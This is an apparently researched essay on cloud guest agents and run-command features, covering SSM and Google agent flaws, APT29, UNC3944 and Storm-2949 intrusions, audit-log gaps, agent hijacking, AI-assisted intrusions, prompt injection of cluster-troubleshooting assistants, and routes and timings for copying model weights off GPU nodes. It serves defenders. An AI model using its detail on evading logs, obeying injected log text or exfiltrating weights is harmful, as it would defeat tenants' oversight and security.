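An agent running as root can write to any file, so it must check names that someone else has chosen. The SSM Agent creates a directory named after each step in a command document, puts the step's script there and runs it as root. In February 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found that the agent accepted step names that pointed to a different part of the disk. A document could therefore make the agent create directories and run scripts almost anywhere on the machine, as Beber explains in *Path Traversal Vulnerability in AWS SSM Agent's Plugin ID Validation*.

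AWS released a corrected version, 3.3.1957.0, on 5 March 2025, three weeks after Beber's report. The Hacker News' *Amazon EC2 SSM Agent Flaw* (2025) publicised the flaw in April.

Beber describes the flaw as a possible way to gain higher privileges, but it probably gave an attacker little. Exploiting it required tenant credentials with permission to create and run a document, and anyone who had those could normally have the agent run any script in the document as root. The flaw mainly let an attacker put files where the tenant might not look for them.

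On 28 August 2026, AWS disclosed a similar flaw that was more serious because it broke a limit that tenants might rely on. A tenant can restrict a person to one document, AWS-DownloadContent, which copies files to a machine. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-81849* (2026), the agent didn't properly check the names of files it fetched from S3, AWS's storage service. A person with only this permission could name a file so that the agent saved it outside the download directory. Since the agent writes as root, the person could overwrite a sensitive system file and might then be able to run any code as root. Version 3.3.4515.0 fixes the flaw, and AWS offers no workaround for tenants who can't upgrade.

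Both flaws required cloud permissions, but a local process could exploit an earlier one without any. According to Tenable's *Amazon SSM Agent < 3.1.1208.0*, when certain events happened in a particular order, older versions of the agent created a sudoers file that any user could edit. Sudoers files list who may act as root, so a local process could edit the file to give itself root access.

Google's guest agent also inserted usernames into a system command without checking them when it created accounts from login keys in the metadata. In *How Cymulate Discovered an Abuse Risk in Google Cloud Platform (GCP)*, Beber found that a username containing spaces could add options to the command, such as ones that set a chosen password or put the account in an administrators' group.

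Here, too, the attacker needed a permission that already gave root access. Beber calls the finding an "abuse risk" and recommends OS Login, with an organisation-wide policy that requires it in new projects so that someone who can edit the metadata can't turn it off.

### False metadata servers on Google Cloud

Google's guest agent creates the accounts that the metadata server lists, so an attacker who can impersonate that server can get root. The agent finds the server by name, and for years it could not check that the right server had answered.

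A May 2014 message archived by Openwall (2014) described a simple attack. Someone with permission to create machines in a project could name a new one "metadata". Google's internal name service would then direct the other machines' requests to it, and the attacker could take over every machine in the project, which permission to create machines shouldn't allow.

A flaw disclosed in 2020 let an ordinary user do something similar from inside the machine. A Linux machine gets its network address through a protocol called DHCP, in which it sends a request with a transaction number and accepts a reply that repeats the number. OS Login gave its users access to the system log, which contained this number. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-8903*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws, a user with only ordinary login permission could use the number to change the machine's network settings and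 redirect the metadata server's name. The user could then use a false metadata server to make OS Login grant them administrator rights. The flaw affected versions 20190304 to 20200507 of OS Login.

Imre Rad, a security researcher, found that an attacker could also guess the number from outside the machine, because the DHCP software calculated it from the time and other predictable values. The attacker would send a flood of forged replies until one matched. The guest agent would then contact the attacker's server and install the attacker's login key.

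In theory, an outsider on the network could do this without credentials. But Rad told SecurityWeek (*Google Working on Patching GCP Vulnerability That Allows VM Takeover*) that an attack was difficult from the internet and relatively easy from another machine on the same subnetwork. He reported the flaw in September 2020 and published it in June 2021 because Google still hadn't fixed it. By then Google had blocked attacks from the internet. It advised tenants with untrusted machines on their networks to block incoming traffic on UDP port 68, and completed the fix by the end of July 2021.

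The encrypted connection that Google now offers on Shielded VMs prevents this kind of impersonation. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* explains that Google creates a root certificate for each machine and passes it to the guest through the virtual firmware, not over the network. The guest uses this certificate to check the server's identity, so taking over the server's name isn't enough to impersonate it.

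The certificates don't restrict local processes, because Google deliberately lets all of them read the client certificate so that they can still use the metadata server. Google tells tenants to isolate any process that shouldn't have access. The unencrypted address also still works, without the certificates' protection. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* still labelled the encrypted connection a preview.

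### Flaws in optional agents in 2026

Azure can install Windows Admin Center, a management tool, as an extension on a Windows machine so that an administrator can manage the machine from Azure's portal. Her browser sends two tokens. The first shows that she is allowed to use the tool, and it works for every machine she can manage with it. The second is tied to her browser and is meant to stop a thief from using the first if it is stolen. But Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) found in *CVE-2026-20965* that the software didn't check whether both tokens belonged to the same person.

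To exploit this, an intruder needed administrator rights on one machine and had to wait for a more powerful administrator to connect to it. The intruder could replace the real service with a fake one that collected the second administrator's permission token. With that token and a browser token from their own Azure account, the intruder could run commands on any other machine that administrator could manage with the tool. A local process could therefore gain some of the powers of someone with tenant credentials. Microsoft released a fixed version, 0.70.00, on 13 January 2026, and Kalendarov and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks.

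Azure Arc lets tenants manage machines outside Azure, such as their own servers, through Azure's control plane. Its agent includes a local service that supplies the machine's cloud identity, and on Windows an ordinary user could impersonate that service. The real service started some time after boot, so the user could start a fake one first, and other parts of the agent accepted its responses. Cymulate reported that the user could become SYSTEM, take over the machine's cloud identity and connect the machine to a different tenant. The attack required a restart. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.61 on 10 March 2026.

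The Azure Monitor Agent, which replaced the agent that had brought OMI to many machines, had a flaw that let ordinary Windows users gain higher privileges. One component looked for a settings file in a location that didn't exist but that these users could write to, so a user could put a specially made file there. According to Kroll's *From Engagement to Exploit*, the flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.42.0, and tenants needed to install an update.

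From July 2025, a built-in startup script in Vertex AI Workbench, Google's service for developing machine-learning models, let attackers steal other users' access tokens, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026). Google could fix the flaw without its customers' help and had done so by 30 January 2026.

Agents also inherit flaws from the software libraries they include. In July 2026, SUSE released an update to its copy of Google's guest agent that fixed 15 vulnerabilities. LinuxSecurity's *SUSE Google Guest Agent Important Security Issues Advisory 2026-22423-1* (2026) attributes several of them to libraries for network communication and encryption. An attacker can exploit a library flaw only if the agent uses the faulty code, so some of the 15 may not have been exploitable.

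### Azure's Metadata Security Protocol

Azure's metadata service and WireServer used to trust the whole virtual machine. The Metadata Security Protocol (MSP), which makes them check each request, became generally available on 19 November 2025 (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*).

The protocol relies on another program in the guest, the Guest Proxy Agent. Microsoft describes how it works:

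1. When Azure sets up the machine, the metadata service and the proxy agree on a long-lived secret.
2. When a process sends a request to the metadata service or WireServer, the proxy intercepts it using eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the operating system's kernel.
3. The proxy identifies the process and the user who is running it.
4. It compares them with an allowlist, which the tenant keeps in the machine's description in Azure.
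5. If the list permits the request, the proxy uses the secret to calculate a signature and attaches it.
6. The service checks the signature and refuses any request without a valid one.

The last step is the main improvement. Previously, WireServer responded to any process that got around the firewall rule, as Litvak's did, because it had no other check. With the protocol, a request that bypasses the proxy has no signature and fails. This should also stop a container or nested virtual machine that can reach the services only because of a network mistake. Microsoft was particularly concerned about cloud services that run customers' untrusted code on a machine belonging to someone else.

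After the protocol is turned on, every user can still query the metadata service by default, which supplies the instance role's credentials, and root can still query WireServer. To tighten access, a tenant has to write an allowlist, which can restrict a particular process to particular addresses. Shaik recommends starting in audit mode, which records requests without blocking them, then using the records to write the list before enforcing it.

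Tenants have to opt in to the protocol, and for a new machine they do this in its settings, according to Microsoft. In March 2026, the protocol supported recent versions of Windows, Ubuntu and Microsoft's own Linux, but not Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 or machines that used Azure Backup.

A machine can have the proxy installed without the protocol being on. A reader of Shaik's announcement found the proxy in an Ubuntu image from December 2025 and asked whether Azure had enabled it by default. Jehudi (2025), in *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*, had explained that installing Ubuntu's package doesn't protect the machine until the tenant enables the protocol in Azure.

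### Limits of the protocol

The protocol works best against local processes that have no legitimate reason to use the channel. It is weaker when an outsider tricks an application that needs the channel. If a web application needs the instance role's credentials, the tenant has to put it on the allowlist, and the proxy can't distinguish the application's normal requests from those forged by an outsider. Limiting the application to the addresses it needs reduces the damage.

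An intruder with root access inside the guest is harder to contain. NetSPI's method should still work under the default rules, because the proxy signs root's requests to WireServer. A stricter allowlist could reserve WireServer for the Azure agent, but an intruder with root may be able to tamper with the proxy and its secret, which are also inside the guest.

The protocol doesn't restrict someone whose tenant credentials let them use Run Command. The Azure agent has to be on the allowlist to work, so the proxy signs the agent's request for new instructions, and the agent runs that person's script as root. Someone who can edit the machine's description in Azure may also be able to change the allowlist or turn the protocol off.

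The signatures also don't restrict the operator, because Azure's own systems set up the secret, check the signatures and write the instructions that the agent collects. A valid signature identifies the requesting process to Azure, but it doesn't give the tenant any way to refuse the instructions that come back.

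## Intruders who used the clouds' own command features, 2020 to 2026

The command features are designed to run scripts as root, so an intruder with the right cloud permission doesn't need a flaw in an agent. In *NOBELIUM targeting delegated administrative privileges to facilitate broader attacks*, its 2021 account of the first well-documented campaign of this kind, Microsoft said the attacks were "not the result of a product security vulnerability".

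### APT29 and the service providers

APT29, which Microsoft then called NOBELIUM, is the Russian group behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise. From May 2021, Microsoft saw it target companies in the United States and Europe that manage cloud accounts for others, where one break-in could give it access to many customers. In one intrusion, the group went through four providers in turn to reach its target.

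*Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways the group got its credentials. At one provider, the group took over an account for the company's private network. Elsewhere, it used a stolen session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. It probably got the token from criminals who had infected the user's computer. It also sent login requests to a user's phone until the user approved one.

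At one or more providers, the group took over an account that could use Admin on Behalf Of, a feature that makes a reseller's staff owners of the Azure subscriptions they set up for customers, with full control of everything inside. The group then used Run Command to run commands as SYSTEM on virtual machines in those subscriptions. In another case, it used Run Command on many customer machines to look around, steal credentials and install BEACON, a remote-control program from a commercial security-testing toolkit. Once BEACON was running, the group no longer needed Run Command, so Azure's log of commands would have recorded only the start of the intrusion.

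According to Microsoft, providers and customers often left this kind of delegated access in place after they had stopped using it.

Microsoft detected the campaign and notified the victims it knew of, which may be how some of them learned of the intrusion. The group was hard to spot because on some machines it stopped the logging programs and cleared the Windows event logs. It also made its logins look ordinary by connecting through home internet addresses and, in one campaign, from an Azure machine close to the provider's own.

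In March 2023, MITRE ATT&CK gave the technique its own entry, T1651. The entry classes it as a way of executing code, which means the intruder must already have access to the cloud account. APT29 is the only group listed as an example. Intruders don't have to write their own software to send these commands, because the entry lists two existing tools that can do it, AADInternals for Azure and Pacu for AWS. Four of the entry's contributors had already written a guide for defenders, *Azure Run Command for Dummies*, after the APT29 intrusions (Bataille, Vejlby and colleagues).

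### UNC3944 and the serial consoles

UNC3944 is Mandiant's name for a criminal group that overlaps with Scattered Spider. Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023) describes how the group used phone calls and text messages to trick people into giving up their credentials. The group also used SIM swapping, in which criminals get a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card they control and then receive the victim's login codes. According to Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), the group mostly attacked telecommunications companies at first, to support these swaps, and turned to ransomware and extortion in early 2023.

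Mandiant identified the group's activity in Azure in 2022, according to Wiz's *SIM swapping to serial port abuse* (2023). The group took over administrators' accounts through phishing and SIM swapping, then used the serial console to install commercial remote-management programs on virtual machines (Venkat, 2023, *Attacker uses the Azure Serial Console to gain access to Microsoft VM*). Before that, it ran Azure extensions inside the machines to learn about them, according to Mandiant, quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Azure VMs Hijacked in Cloud Cyberattack*.

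The console was useful because the tenant's firewalls don't cover it. According to SC Media's *Threat actor bypasses detection, protections in Microsoft Azure Serial Console*, the console let the group get around many of Azure's defences and gave it full administrative access to Windows machines. An intruder who can reset a local password from Azure can easily get past the Windows login prompt. The remote-management programs then gave the group a more convenient way back in. Many companies use such programs legitimately, and their makers digitally sign them, so security software often raises no alert.

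The same group used AWS's features, according to *Living off the Cloud*, Roddie-Fonseca's summary for investigators, which relies on a CISA advisory from November 2023. The group used Systems Manager to list the software on all of a victim's machines, then sent commands to move into them and gather data to steal. It also turned on the EC2 Serial Console. AWS leaves that console off by default, but an intruder can turn it on if the stolen identity has permission.

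### Storm-2949 in 2026

In May, Microsoft (2026) published a more detailed account of how a group it calls Storm-2949 broke into a company. The group used the company's password-reset system to start a reset for an employee and, Microsoft believes with high confidence, persuaded the employee to approve the security prompts, perhaps by posing as IT support. It could then set a new password, remove the employee's login methods and register its own phone. The victims included IT staff and senior managers.

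Some of these accounts had powerful roles in Azure. The group used the VMAccess extension to create an administrator account on one virtual machine. It then used Run Command for two purposes:

- **To reach more of the cloud account.** A script asked the metadata service for the machine's own cloud credentials and tried to use them to read secrets from a key vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. This failed because the machine's identity didn't have permission.
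- **To stay on the machines.** Another script tried to disable parts of Microsoft's antivirus software, installed a remote-management program called ScreenConnect, disguised it as part of Windows and tried to erase the evidence.

The group used ScreenConnect to search the machines for certificates and passwords, but Microsoft says the machines held little of what the group wanted. Most of the stolen data came from elsewhere. One compromised user owned a key vault, and within four minutes the group had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. The group also used stolen keys to download large amounts of data from Azure storage over several days.

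Run Command was therefore secondary in this intrusion. The outcome might have been different if the machines had held the valuable data, as a machine running an AI model does. The failed script also shows the benefit of giving a machine's identity few permissions, although the group found the secrets through a person's account instead.

Defender, a security product that Microsoft sells, raised several alerts during the intrusion, and analysts used them to connect events in the cloud with events on the machines. Microsoft presents this as evidence for using such a product, but it says only that the alerts helped analysts understand the attack, and the theft from storage had gone on for days.

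### Intrusions that used AI

In November 2025, an intruder with leaked AWS keys took eight minutes to go from first stealing credentials to running code in Lambda, an AWS service for small programs. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), researchers at Sysdig, the security company that investigated, thought an AI model had written the code because it was thoroughly commented, handled errors carefully and appeared quickly. The intruder used 19 identities, which made the activity harder to follow.

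The stolen keys gave the intruder broad read access to the account. Sysdig found that the intruder listed resources in many services, including Systems Manager, and took an interest in AI services after finding storage related to AI models. After gaining administrator rights, the intruder started a GPU machine that cost about $33 an hour and gave it a boot script through user data. The script installed machine-learning software and opened JupyterLab, a browser-based programming tool, to the public internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the intruder could have kept using the machine through JupyterLab even after the victim revoked the stolen AWS credentials.

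This is the clearest AI-assisted case involving a feature covered in this history, but the feature was a boot script on a new machine rather than a command sent to one already in use. The evidence concerns only who wrote the code, so a person may still have been choosing each step.

AI agents had more control in a ransomware attack described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, while agents mapped the network, collected passwords and took over the system that stored the company's secrets. This took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The agents also stole cloud keys and used the victim's AI services to continue the attack, but Unit 42 doesn't mention run commands.

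On 10 May 2026, another intruder's agent used stolen AWS credentials to get an SSH key, then went through a bastion host to reach a database and copy it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud infrastructure*. The agent used the older SSH route, although a single API call can run a command on a machine if the stolen identity has the right permission. Software can make API calls easily, so attackers' agents probably use the command features too.

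### What the clouds' audit logs record

The clouds record the use of these features in the tenant's audit log, which AWS calls CloudTrail and Azure calls the Activity Log. The most important events are these:

| Action | Event in the log | Does it include the text of the commands? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Run Command | SendCommand | No, AWS removes it |
| AWS Session Manager | StartSession | No |
| EC2 Serial Console | EnableSerialConsoleAccess, SendSerialConsoleSSHPublicKey | No |
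| Azure action Run Command | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action | No |
| Azure managed Run Command | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommands/write | No |
| Azure Serial Console | Microsoft.SerialConsole/serialPorts/connect/action | No |

A SendCommand event records the caller's identity, the time, the target machines and the command document. For a general document such as AWS-RunShellScript, an investigator can see that someone ran something as root, but not the command itself, which would be the most useful fact. Roddie-Fonseca explains that AWS removes the command deliberately. This is reasonable, since commands often contain passwords and many people may be able to read the log. Azure's event records the caller, their network address and the machine, but also omits the script.

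The managed form of Run Command doesn't always produce the event that the action form does, so a company that watches only for that older event can miss managed commands. An alert for the managed event won't go off if it misspells the event's name, and two sources spell it differently. Roddie-Fonseca uses a singular "runCommand", whereas CraftedSignal's *Azure VM Managed Run Command Abuse for Execution and Persistence* (2026) uses the plural, which matches Microsoft's list of permissions.

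Azure keeps its Activity Log for 90 days by default, and tenants can't recover older events they haven't exported. Defenders have less guidance for Google Cloud. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Cloud Administration Command* (2025) names OS Config, which runs Google's OS policies, as the service to monitor.

Since the log doesn't show what a command did, defenders mostly look for unusual circumstances. MITRE suggests checking for commands from unexpected users or outside maintenance hours. Elastic's ready-made alert, *Azure VM Serial Console Connection with Unusual User and ASN*, fires when an identity opens the console from an internet provider it hasn't used recently. This might catch a careless intruder, but APT29 habitually connected from ordinary-looking addresses, which was a way to defeat this sort of check.

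### What only the guest records

An investigator usually has to look inside the guest to find out what a command did. On Azure's Linux machines, the agent saves each Run Command script in its own directory with its output and any errors, and a separate log records when each script ran. On Windows, the agent saves the script and a status file with the output and the time, but Roddie-Fonseca warns that it may delete these files afterwards, so investigators should copy them early. The SSM Agent also keeps a log and command output on the machine.

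An intruder with root can delete or change these files, so they are weak evidence. Storm-2949's script tried to do this as part of its normal run. Logs are more reliable if the machine sends them elsewhere as it writes them, which the tenant has to set up before an intrusion. On Windows, a setting called script block logging records the text of PowerShell scripts even when the author has disguised it.

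Security software can also track which program started which. Many commands are harmless when an administrator types them but suspicious when a guest agent starts them. Bataille and colleagues cite a command that shows the current user's name, which intruders often run first to check what access they have. They note that the malicious commands Mandiant saw in its investigations used familiar techniques, so existing alerts for suspicious commands still work. A company that never uses Run Command can treat any program started through it as a warning. This is much harder for a company that uses its agents every day for patches and routine scripts.

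Serial console sessions leave fewer traces because the user types directly into the guest. Microsoft's *Azure serial console attack and defense part 2* (2023) advises tenants to install monitoring programs on Linux machines to capture this activity. If boot diagnostics is on, its logs may also contain text shown on the console.

Investigators need both the cloud's log and the guest's own records. Palo Alto Networks' *Living Off the Cloud* (2026) explains that the cloud's log can show that an identity sent a PowerShell command to three machines, but not that the script downloaded a remote-control program. The guest's records show the download, but not who in the cloud sent the command. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that combines the two kinds of record, but these limits apply to any investigator.

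Bataille and colleagues also warn that removing the agent to block Run Command could lead an intruder with control of the Azure account to copy the machine's disk instead, which monitoring inside the guest wouldn't detect.

### An SSM Agent that answers to someone else

In July 2023, the security company Mitiga showed that an intruder could make a genuine SSM Agent run commands from a different AWS account (*Abusing the SSM Agent as a Remote Access Trojan*, 2023). Its researchers used hybrid activation, which is meant for a company's own servers, to register an ordinary AWS virtual machine with an account that didn't own it.

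Mitiga demonstrated two versions of the attack. In the first, the intruder takes over the existing agent and makes it accept commands from the intruder's account, even after a restart. This requires root or administrator rights. In the second, the intruder runs another copy of the agent while the original continues to work for the tenant. On Linux, one form of this doesn't need root, though the intruder must already be able to run programs on the machine. The researchers also got the agent to take commands from their own server, outside AWS.

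The technique therefore lets an intruder keep control of a machine they have already broken into. Its main advantage is that the intruder keeps this control even if the tenant revokes every stolen cloud credential. The commands come from the intruder's account, so they don't appear as SendCommand events in the tenant's log. Roddie-Fonseca recommends an alert for CreateActivation, the event that records a new hybrid activation. But the alert would catch only activations made in the tenant's account, because an activation made in the intruder's account is recorded in the intruder's log.

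Other signs of a hijacked agent are that it stops reporting to the tenant's Systems Manager and stores a new machine identity on the disk. The second version of the attack leaves two agents running instead of one. For machines that reach Systems Manager through a private connection, AWS suggested a rule that accepts commands only from the tenant's own account or organisation.

Mitiga presented this as research and didn't report any intruder using it. SiliconANGLE's *Mitiga report reveals unique way to abuse AWS Systems Manager agent* (2023) repeated Mitiga's warning that real attackers could use it.

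### Why security tools trust the agent

Antivirus and endpoint detection products tend to accept the SSM Agent at first because Amazon signs it and many AWS images include it, according to Mitiga. Some companies also put it on an allowlist, which makes these products ignore it. An intruder who uses the agent doesn't need to install a remote-control program that the products might recognise.

The agent's normal behaviour also helps hide an intruder. It connects to a server outside the machine, receives instructions, and runs scripts as root, just as an intruder's remote-control program does. The agent's signature shows that Amazon made it and that nobody has altered it, but not whose commands it is running.

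Mitiga recommends taking the SSM Agent off allowlists so that security products examine what it does. This will produce some false alarms because administrators and intruders use the agent for many of the same tasks, so someone has to check the alerts against the cloud's log.

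## How the command path reaches GPU hosts that hold model weights

Storm-2949 found little of value on the virtual machines it broke into in 2026. A machine that trains or runs an AI model is a more valuable target, because the model's weights must be in its memory in usable form. Cloud companies manage these machines with much the same agents and command features as their other servers. On AWS's main service for training large models, the documented way to connect to a machine is through the agent.

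### Root sessions on HyperPod

Amazon SageMaker HyperPod provides clusters of GPU machines, called nodes, for training and running large models. It replaces broken nodes automatically so that long training jobs can continue. Either Kubernetes or Slurm, a job scheduler from supercomputing, assigns work to the nodes.

Administrators reach the nodes through Systems Manager. For Slurm clusters, AWS's *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* says that opening a session with StartSession "initially connects you as the root user". Administrators are supposed to switch to an ordinary account before running jobs. They can also use SSH, but the connection runs inside a Systems Manager session.

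AWS's pages give different starting accounts for sessions. According to *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access*, every session starts as ssm-user by default. On ordinary AWS machines that account can run any command as root, so the difference may not matter much. A tenant can avoid both defaults by tagging each person's cloud identity with a Linux username, so that sessions open in that person's own account.

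Even a user with a personal account may be able to become root. AWS's sample script for adding users to a Slurm cluster makes administrator rights optional and off by default, but it puts every new user in the docker group on the head node, the machine that assigns jobs. Members of that group can usually become root by starting a container with access to the whole disk. The script also creates accounts on all the other nodes with a single command from the head node, so someone with root on the head node can probably get root across the cluster.

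HyperPod also runs setup scripts from the tenant's storage when it creates or updates a cluster. The scripts can create user accounts, so they need root. Anyone who can change those files could choose what runs on the nodes. Google warns about the same weakness in startup scripts kept in storage.

Until February 2026, administrators had to assemble a node's address from three identifiers to open a session on it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports node actions from the console* (2026) announced a button that opens a session on any node from the web console. Administrators can also reboot, replace or delete several nodes at once from the same page. Someone with a stolen console login therefore no longer needs to learn how HyperPod names its machines.

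### AI agents with the same access

AWS has also made this route available to AI agents. On 1 June 2026, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now offers troubleshooting skills for AI coding assistants* (2026) introduced skills for assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro. Skills are written instructions and scripts that an assistant loads for a particular job. With these, the assistant collects evidence from the nodes through Systems Manager, looks for a fault and recommends a repair. AWS says that without them, engineers often have to connect to the nodes themselves and read logs from dozens of machines.

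The other HyperPod skills depend on *HyperPod SSM Access* to reach the nodes. This skill comes from AWS Labs, which publishes AWS's open-source projects. It describes Systems Manager as the "primary interface" to the nodes. An assistant can use the skill to run commands, install packages, and copy files to and from a node. The commands run as root by default. AWS allows an account to open three sessions per second, so an assistant could send a command to 1,000 nodes in under six minutes.

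SendCommand doesn't work on HyperPod nodes, so the skill runs each of these commands by opening a session that closes afterward. Opening the session requires the StartSession permission and logs an event of the same name. Blocking SendCommand therefore doesn't stop commands on a tenant's HyperPod nodes, and alerts set only for SendCommand events don't detect them.

The skill uses the AWS credentials the engineer has already set up, so an assistant with those credentials could call the same API without it. But engineers are more likely to let an assistant do something when the cloud provider has published instructions for it. The skill first appeared in the skills.sh directory on 1 April 2026, and its entry there, *hyperpod-ssm*, has counted 156 installations. The real number is probably higher, since AWS's *Installing Amazon SageMaker AI skills* describes other ways to install its skills.

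One of the more cautious skills diagnoses a single faulty node. According to Claude Marketplaces' *HyperPod Node Debugger*, it only reads information, then shows the engineer the commands that would fix the problem and leaves her to approve each destructive step. This is sensible, but the restriction is only an instruction to the model. The skill doesn't narrow the engineer's credentials, so they still allow the same actions if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

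An AI agent can also take instructions from the wrong source. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) counts autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders, alongside employees and contractors. It also describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. An assistant that troubleshoots a cluster reads many logs, and these can contain text that outsiders wrote, for example when an error message repeats a user's request. If such text misled an assistant with root on the nodes, whoever wrote it could run commands there without any cloud credentials.

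### Other clouds and other services

On HyperPod clusters that use Kubernetes, the models run in containers, but a Systems Manager session opens on the underlying machine. AWS's *SSM Login* recommends such a session for problems that engineers can't investigate from inside a container, such as a full disk or low-level GPU errors. The session again starts as root, and from it a user can see into every container on the node.

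AWS is stricter about SageMaker's inference endpoints, the machines that serve a tenant's finished model. Systems Manager can open a shell inside the container that holds the model, but only if AWS Support has approved the account and the tenant has turned the feature on. AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot issues that occur when I use Systems Manager* advises tenants to use the feature on test endpoints instead of live ones because it might affect performance. A shell in a container that holds live weights is also a security risk.

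Azure's GPU machines are virtual machines that use the same agent as the others, and Microsoft's list of restrictions on Run Command doesn't exclude them. Microsoft says the managed form of Run Command also supports scale sets that grow, which suggests that a tenant can have each new machine run a command as it joins. Nodes in Azure's Kubernetes service have the agent too. The node setup script that Mandiant's researchers decrypted in 2024 had reached the node through the agent.

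On Google Cloud, a GPU machine created from one of Google's public images includes the guest environment, so anyone who can edit the machine's metadata can get root access there too.

On any cloud, someone with permission to start a privileged Kubernetes container, which lacks the usual isolation, can get root on the node without using the cloud's management API. A tenant who has restricted the cloud's run commands still has to restrict this permission.

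CoreWeave, a cloud that specialises in GPUs, says it runs Kubernetes directly on physical servers, without a hypervisor, and gives tenants privileged access to the cluster. CoreWeave's staff typically reach the servers over SSH. An employee has to request access, and a person the tenant has appointed has to approve it. The approval expires after eight hours, and CoreWeave logs what the employee does. The tenant learns that a CoreWeave employee wants to log in, but has to trust CoreWeave to enforce the approval requirement.

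Lambda, another GPU cloud, has an optional guest agent that tenants install themselves. It sends figures for charts, such as GPU and memory use, to Lambda's systems, according to Lambda's *Guest Agent*.

### What root can reach on a GPU node

Files are the easiest things to copy. A node often has the weights on a local disk or on a file system shared with the rest of the cluster. Training jobs also save their complete progress in checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. Root can read all of these files unless they are encrypted with a key that the node can't get.

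Root can also read the weights in the node's ordinary memory. While the model runs, the weights sit in the GPU's own high-speed memory because the GPU may have to reread them for each piece of text it produces, as Guo and Tomlinson explain.

Programs use the GPU through a driver, which is part of the operating system and therefore under root's control. Root can copy the weights out of GPU memory by taking over the program that owns that memory or by replacing software between the program and the GPU. Preventing this requires a GPU that can reject requests from the machine it is plugged into. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) require this for the most sensitive models and find that commercial chips do not yet meet the requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of GPU memory depends on a protected environment in the CPU.

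If a model is too large for one node, each node's GPUs hold only part of it, and an intruder would need root on several nodes to get the whole model from GPU memory. This gives the tenant little protection if the shared file system holds a complete checkpoint.

Many tenants keep finished weights in cloud storage, and their nodes use the instance role to download them. Anyone with root on any node can do the same, without needing access to a GPU. The role may also allow writes. According to skills.sh's *hyperpod-issue-report*, one of AWS's troubleshooting skills collects logs from many nodes and requires them to have a role that can read and write a storage bucket. This exposes little if the tenant creates a separate bucket for the reports, but if the tenant reuses the bucket that holds checkpoints, every node can read and overwrite them.

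### How long it would take to copy a model

If a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, its weights take up 1 terabyte (TB).

The action form of Azure Run Command returns at most 4,096 bytes of output and takes at least about 20 seconds per command. A thief who used it to print one terabyte of model weights would need about 244 million commands. A machine runs only one at a time, so the copy would take about 155 years, or more than 200 if the thief had to encode the data as text. But a program that the thief starts on the machine can open its own network connection. At 10 gigabits per second, it could send the terabyte in about 13 minutes.

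| Route out of the machine | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Azure's action Run Command | About 205 bytes per second | About 155 years |
| Google Cloud's serial port | About 11.5 kilobytes per second | About 2 years and 9 months |
| Network connection limited to 1 megabit per second | 125 kilobytes per second | About 3 months |
| Network connection at 10 gigabits per second | 1.25 gigabytes per second | About 13 minutes |

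A thief with access to a thousand machines that hold the same model could divide the work among them and cut the time from 155 years to about eight weeks. The tenant's activity log would still gain 244 million entries, and Azure would probably limit the requests long before that.

The output of a run command is nearly useless for stealing a large model. The command matters because it runs code as root, and a script of a few hundred bytes is enough for that. Whether an attacker can then copy the weights out depends on how much data the machine can send and where it can send it.

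Some versions of the command path can carry far more than 4,096 bytes. According to Microsoft, Managed Run Command can save a script's full output to an Azure storage address that the command's sender supplies. On AWS, an SSH connection inside a Systems Manager session can copy files, so the tunnel an engineer uses to fix a node can also carry data out of it. A limit on outgoing traffic has to cover these routes as well as ordinary internet connections.

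A firewall that restricts outbound destinations can easily leave a route for stolen weights. Microsoft suggests that tenants who block other outbound traffic allow AzureCloud, a predefined group of addresses, so that Run Command can still return its results. That group also includes addresses used by other Azure customers' machines and storage. A thief could rent a machine or storage there, and the tenant's firewall would allow the weights to be sent to it.

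### Limits on outgoing traffic

A limit on the total data leaving a data centre works against any theft over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief can't have taken more than that, whichever flaw or stolen password they used. The limit works even if the defender doesn't know about the guest agent or an undiscovered flaw.

Any limit on outbound data has to leave room for the model's answers. A limit that made a 1 TB model take a year to steal would allow about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of plain English text (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters on average). That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Text generally compresses better than model weights, so a defender can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further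 and proposes that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

A thief can also compress the weights, with some loss of model quality. Shrinking the copy to a quarter of its size would cut every transfer time in the table to a quarter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

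An intruder with root could remove a limit set inside the guest, so the limit has to be set somewhere that root on the node can't reach, such as the network equipment around the cluster.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had put preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its models' weights. The limits rely on the size of the weights, because a large transfer stands out and security staff can block it. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, but it expected them eventually to become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its systems would still struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to work out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems.

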